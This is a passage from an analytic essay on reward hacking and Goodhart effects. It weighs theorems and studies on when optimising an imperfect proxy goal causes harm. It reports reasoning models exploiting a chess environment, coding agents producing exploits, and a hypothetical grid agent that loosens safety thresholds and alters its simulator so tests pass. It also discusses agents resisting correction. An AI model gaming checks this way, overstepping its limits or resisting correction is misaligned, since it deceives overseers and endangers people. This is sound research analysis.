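Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition counts every pair of policies that the proxy orders wrongly, including pairs involving a policy with a high true reward and a low proxy score, which a search for high proxy scores would rarely visit. For example, they say a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. They also conclude that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized", but that is a claim about where a search ends up, which their theorem doesn't establish.

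Suppose the true and proxy rewards are linear and increase in directions that differ by an angle θ. A small random change then raises one and lowers the other with probability θ/180°, which at 6° is one change in 30. But a step straight in the proxy's direction still raises both rewards. Karwowski and colleagues found that the true reward starts to fall only when the search reaches a limit and has to turn.

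A search doesn't always get that far. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues, who built imperfect proxies by hand for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five. In Karwowski's artificial problems, the failure occurred in 19.3% of cases. Neither figure is an estimate of how often a new search will fail, because the researchers chose the proxies.

Some writers on AI alignment say that current language models rarely show edge instantiation, the tendency towards extreme solutions. They suggest that the models have learned to favour normal behaviour and so act somewhat like quantilizers. Others reply with anecdotes from Minecraft. In one, a player asked an AI agent for protection. Whenever monsters came near, the agent teleported to the player and built walls around the player, who was then safe but couldn't move.

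Two studies provide better evidence than these anecdotes. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites an experiment in which reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 had to beat a chess engine. They often exploited flaws in the chess environment once they inferred that the engine was too strong to beat legally. Gabor and colleagues confirmed 12 exploits in 308 programs written by two coding agents, about 4%.

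That rate fits "seldom", but a batch of 100 independent programs would contain at least one exploit 98% of the time, and a criterion that scores exploits above legitimate programs would select one. The claim that language models behave normally may therefore be true of a single request but not of an evolutionary search that uses the same model to write thousands of candidates.

### How much a safe criterion has to contain

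*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the most ambitious argument that the results can be severe. It studies objectives that depend only on outcomes, not on how an agent brings them about. In its example, a coding agent manages an energy grid's software and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. Together, these changes create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

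Designers could patch this reward once they had thought of the problem. Marklund and colleagues agree that no single bad outcome is inevitable, but they argue that there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance. They make this precise by comparing two baselines.

- The *contemporary value* is the best expected result of a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the true reward. A robot controlled by a random neural network, for instance, falls over and lies there.
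- The *primordial value* is the best expected result of perfectly optimising a reward chosen without any such information. A superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world to suit it.

They assume that the second is much worse than the first, and call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between the two. Their first theorem gives the minimum number of bits of information about the true reward that the proxy must contain to keep the expected result at or above V†:

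information ≥ (1/p) · D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

V̄ is the primordial value, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the results V̄ is based on. D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with the stated probabilities. Each outcome has an average chance, taken over the possible environments, that a fully informed agent could bring it about, and p is the highest of these averages.

The factor 1/p appears because any one good outcome may be unattainable, so the proxy must in effect contain a list of alternatives. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the agent will have to go through about a million on average to find one that is.

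The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns everything about it and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and they are independent of which outcomes the agent can attain. So the theorem assumes that the search succeeds completely, and it adds an argument about how bad the result will be.

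Marklund and colleagues estimate that specifying one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the proxy might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the lower bound on the proxy's size can be far smaller. In the simplest version of their model, each outcome is worth 1 or 0. Suppose 1% are worth 1, the threshold is 0.5, and each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. D is then about 2.3 bits, so the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. Many training datasets contain far more than that, although a proxy that meets the lower bound isn't necessarily safe.

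The two estimates differ so much because the information needed to identify a good outcome depends on how rare good outcomes are. If 1% of outcomes are good, identifying one takes about 6.6 bits, even if a full description of it would fill a terabyte. The larger estimate requires good outcomes to be almost unimaginably rare. They might be that rare among all possible computer logs, most of which are nonsense, but then it's hard to believe that the logs' values are independent, because a person who knows why one meaningless log is worthless also knows why countless others are.

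The second theorem allows some generalisation of this kind by dividing the outcomes into known cells. The true reward is the same throughout each cell and independent between cells. The bound stays the same, except that p now refers to reaching any outcome in a cell. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may not help much, because if the environment is deterministic and similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable, a cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome.

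But larger cells could be much easier to reach. If a cell held 1,000 outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the agent would have about a one-in-1,000 chance of being able to reach at least one. If every cell were like this, the bound would shrink a thousandfold. For a broad cell such as "the grid runs all year without damage", a capable agent might succeed almost every time. The authors acknowledge that their form of generalisation is extreme and leave other forms to future work.

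Many of the searches in the earlier cases also lack the gap between the two baselines. For example, a gait search confined to a simulator would probably, at worst, produce an archive of useless gaits, which is hardly worse than no archive. The theorem is more relevant to a search whose products act in the world while the search is still running.

It also doesn't cover a designer who keeps revising the criterion, as EvoRS does. Marklund and colleagues suggest that this might avoid the failure, since the designer can react to what the agent does and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of.

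Their third theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns limited capability. Start from a uniform mixture of the best uninformed policies, and let the agent maximise

λ · (expected proxy reward) − (KL divergence from that mixture)

where a larger λ means stronger optimisation. However little information the designer can provide, there is some proxy within that limit and some λ above zero for which the expected result beats the contemporary value. The theorem assumes finitely many policies and outcomes, and a chance that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others.

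When λ is close to zero, raising it changes the true value at a rate equal to the covariance of proxy and true reward across the starting mixture. Any proxy with a positive covariance on average therefore helps at first, as the proxies of Gao and colleagues did early in their curves. But the theorem only shows that a suitable λ exists, not how to find it, and the improvement could be tiny.

### Whether anyone can locate the breaking point

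Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can find the right amount of optimisation in advance. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A trained model never fully satisfies its written objective. Its architecture can't represent every function, its data are only a sample, and training stops short of the optimum.
2. The written objective never fully captures what the developer wants.
3. Under strong optimisation, such a discrepancy can be harmless or ruinous. Which it is seems to depend mainly on whether large errors are rarer than large true values.
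4. Nobody can determine this in advance, because the true goal has no mathematical expression. So nobody can locate the point where further optimisation starts to do harm.
5. Highly capable agents tend to protect themselves and resist correction, since this helps with almost any goal. By the time the harm appears, people may be unable to stop it.

They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need to limit optimisation in a principled way, either by stopping training early with a safety margin or by restricting the model's capacity.

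The first two premises are easy to accept, but they establish only that some discrepancy exists, however small. The step from the fourth premise to severe harm is weaker. Maier and colleagues call the ruinous case a "plausible default" because errors can grow in the many directions that the objective leaves open. That is a reason for concern, but not knowing which case applies is not evidence for the worst one. They acknowledge that the mathematical results cover only specific families of distributions.

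A goal without a formula can still be partly measured. People can judge a sample of outcomes while the search runs and use OpenAI's best-of-n method to watch for a decline. This can reveal a gradual decline in time to stop the search, but not a rare exploit outside the sample. The argument that failure is unavoidable is therefore strongest for sudden failures.

The proposed limit also seems hard to set. A safety margin has to be measured from the breaking point, and by the same argument nobody knows where that is. One could choose a very cautious limit, but the argument doesn't show how cautious it would need to be.

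The fifth premise matters most for agents that can act against their developers. If an archive of robot designs passes its breaking point, researchers can usually inspect it, delete the exploits and start again.

### Whether a slightly wrong goal leads to a worthless result

The theorems about omitted goods and rare outcomes have encouraged a general belief that strong optimisation of a slightly wrong goal destroys everything of value. Carlsmith reconstructs the reasoning in an essay. The wrong goal and the right one correlate among familiar options, but extreme optimisation searches a much larger space, where the correlation no longer holds. The outcome there that scores best on the wrong goal is, on average, no better by the right goal than a random arrangement of matter, which is worth nothing.

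Carlsmith doesn't find this argument conclusive, and says it needs a much fuller account of when and why the correlation breaks down. He also points out that the argument applies to people, since their values differ too. Two people who both want to maximise pleasure might disagree slightly about what the best pleasure is, and each would have to regard a future run by the other as worthless. Even someone whose values shifted a little after reading a book would pose the same threat to their earlier self.

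In Carlsmith's view, nobody has yet defended the convenient empirical hypothesis that people would come to agree if they reflected for long enough. But he thinks that many people would do much better than a worthless future. If so, small differences in values aren't always fatal, and the human case may give clues about which differences are.

Others make a similar point with the example of a man who cares about his brother but whose idea of what is good for his brother is surely imperfect. If enough optimisation ruined every imperfect representation of value, the brother should dread the man becoming vastly more intelligent and powerful. Yet most people in the brother's place would expect a good future, at least for themselves. So either the man's idea of his brother's good is perfect after all, or the brother's confidence is misplaced, or enough optimisation does not ruin every imperfect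 representation.

Defenders of the argument reply that people evolved to care for their relatives over many generations, and that people don't search hard enough for the worst effects to appear. Evolution explains where the care came from, but not why it would survive strong optimisation. The second reply may be right, since nobody has ever observed a person with enough power to search that hard.

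The critics add that a sensible agent would know that choosing the top-rated of a trillion plans favours plans rated too highly by mistake, and would therefore decide in some other way. That may be true of a thoughtful person, but it gives little reassurance about MAP-Elites, which keeps the highest-scoring solution in each cell.

The earlier example of a budget split among four goods shows how much the kind of error matters. Leaving one good out of the criterion reduced the true value from 81 to zero. Suppose instead that the criterion multiplies all four amounts but gives one of them 20% too much weight, by raising it to the power 1.2. The best split by this criterion is about 3.43 units of that good and 2.86 of each of the others, with a true value of 80. If the weight is doubled instead, the true value is 66.

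The slightly misweighted criterion is hackable as Skalse and colleagues define the term, because it ranks the new split above the equal one. An unlimited search is certain to find that split. But the loss is about 1%, and further optimisation does not increase it.

This seems to support a common practical reply, that designers should include the missing variables. For example, a car dealer who pays staff by the number of cars sold should also count profit, because otherwise the staff may sell at a loss. On this view, words like "good" stand for a list of unstated requirements, and a designer can find most of them by imagining in advance how a search might satisfy the wording and still give disappointing results.

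The critics agree that this helps but think it describes the hard part of the problem without solving it. People have tried for millennia to define "good", and they took centuries to get from wanting to measure heat to a physical definition of temperature. A designer may list the obvious variables correctly and still miss one that never mattered before because it had always stayed the same.

The list also has to be nearly complete. If 100 variables are relevant and a designer has an independent 99% chance of thinking of each, the chance of including them all is only 37%. Forgetting a variable doesn't always do harm, since sacrificing it may not improve the search's score. But in open-ended exploration, new kinds of outcome can make new variables relevant. For example, hip contact with the ground hardly mattered in Batra's humanoid search as long as the height rule ended every run in which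 the robot fell.
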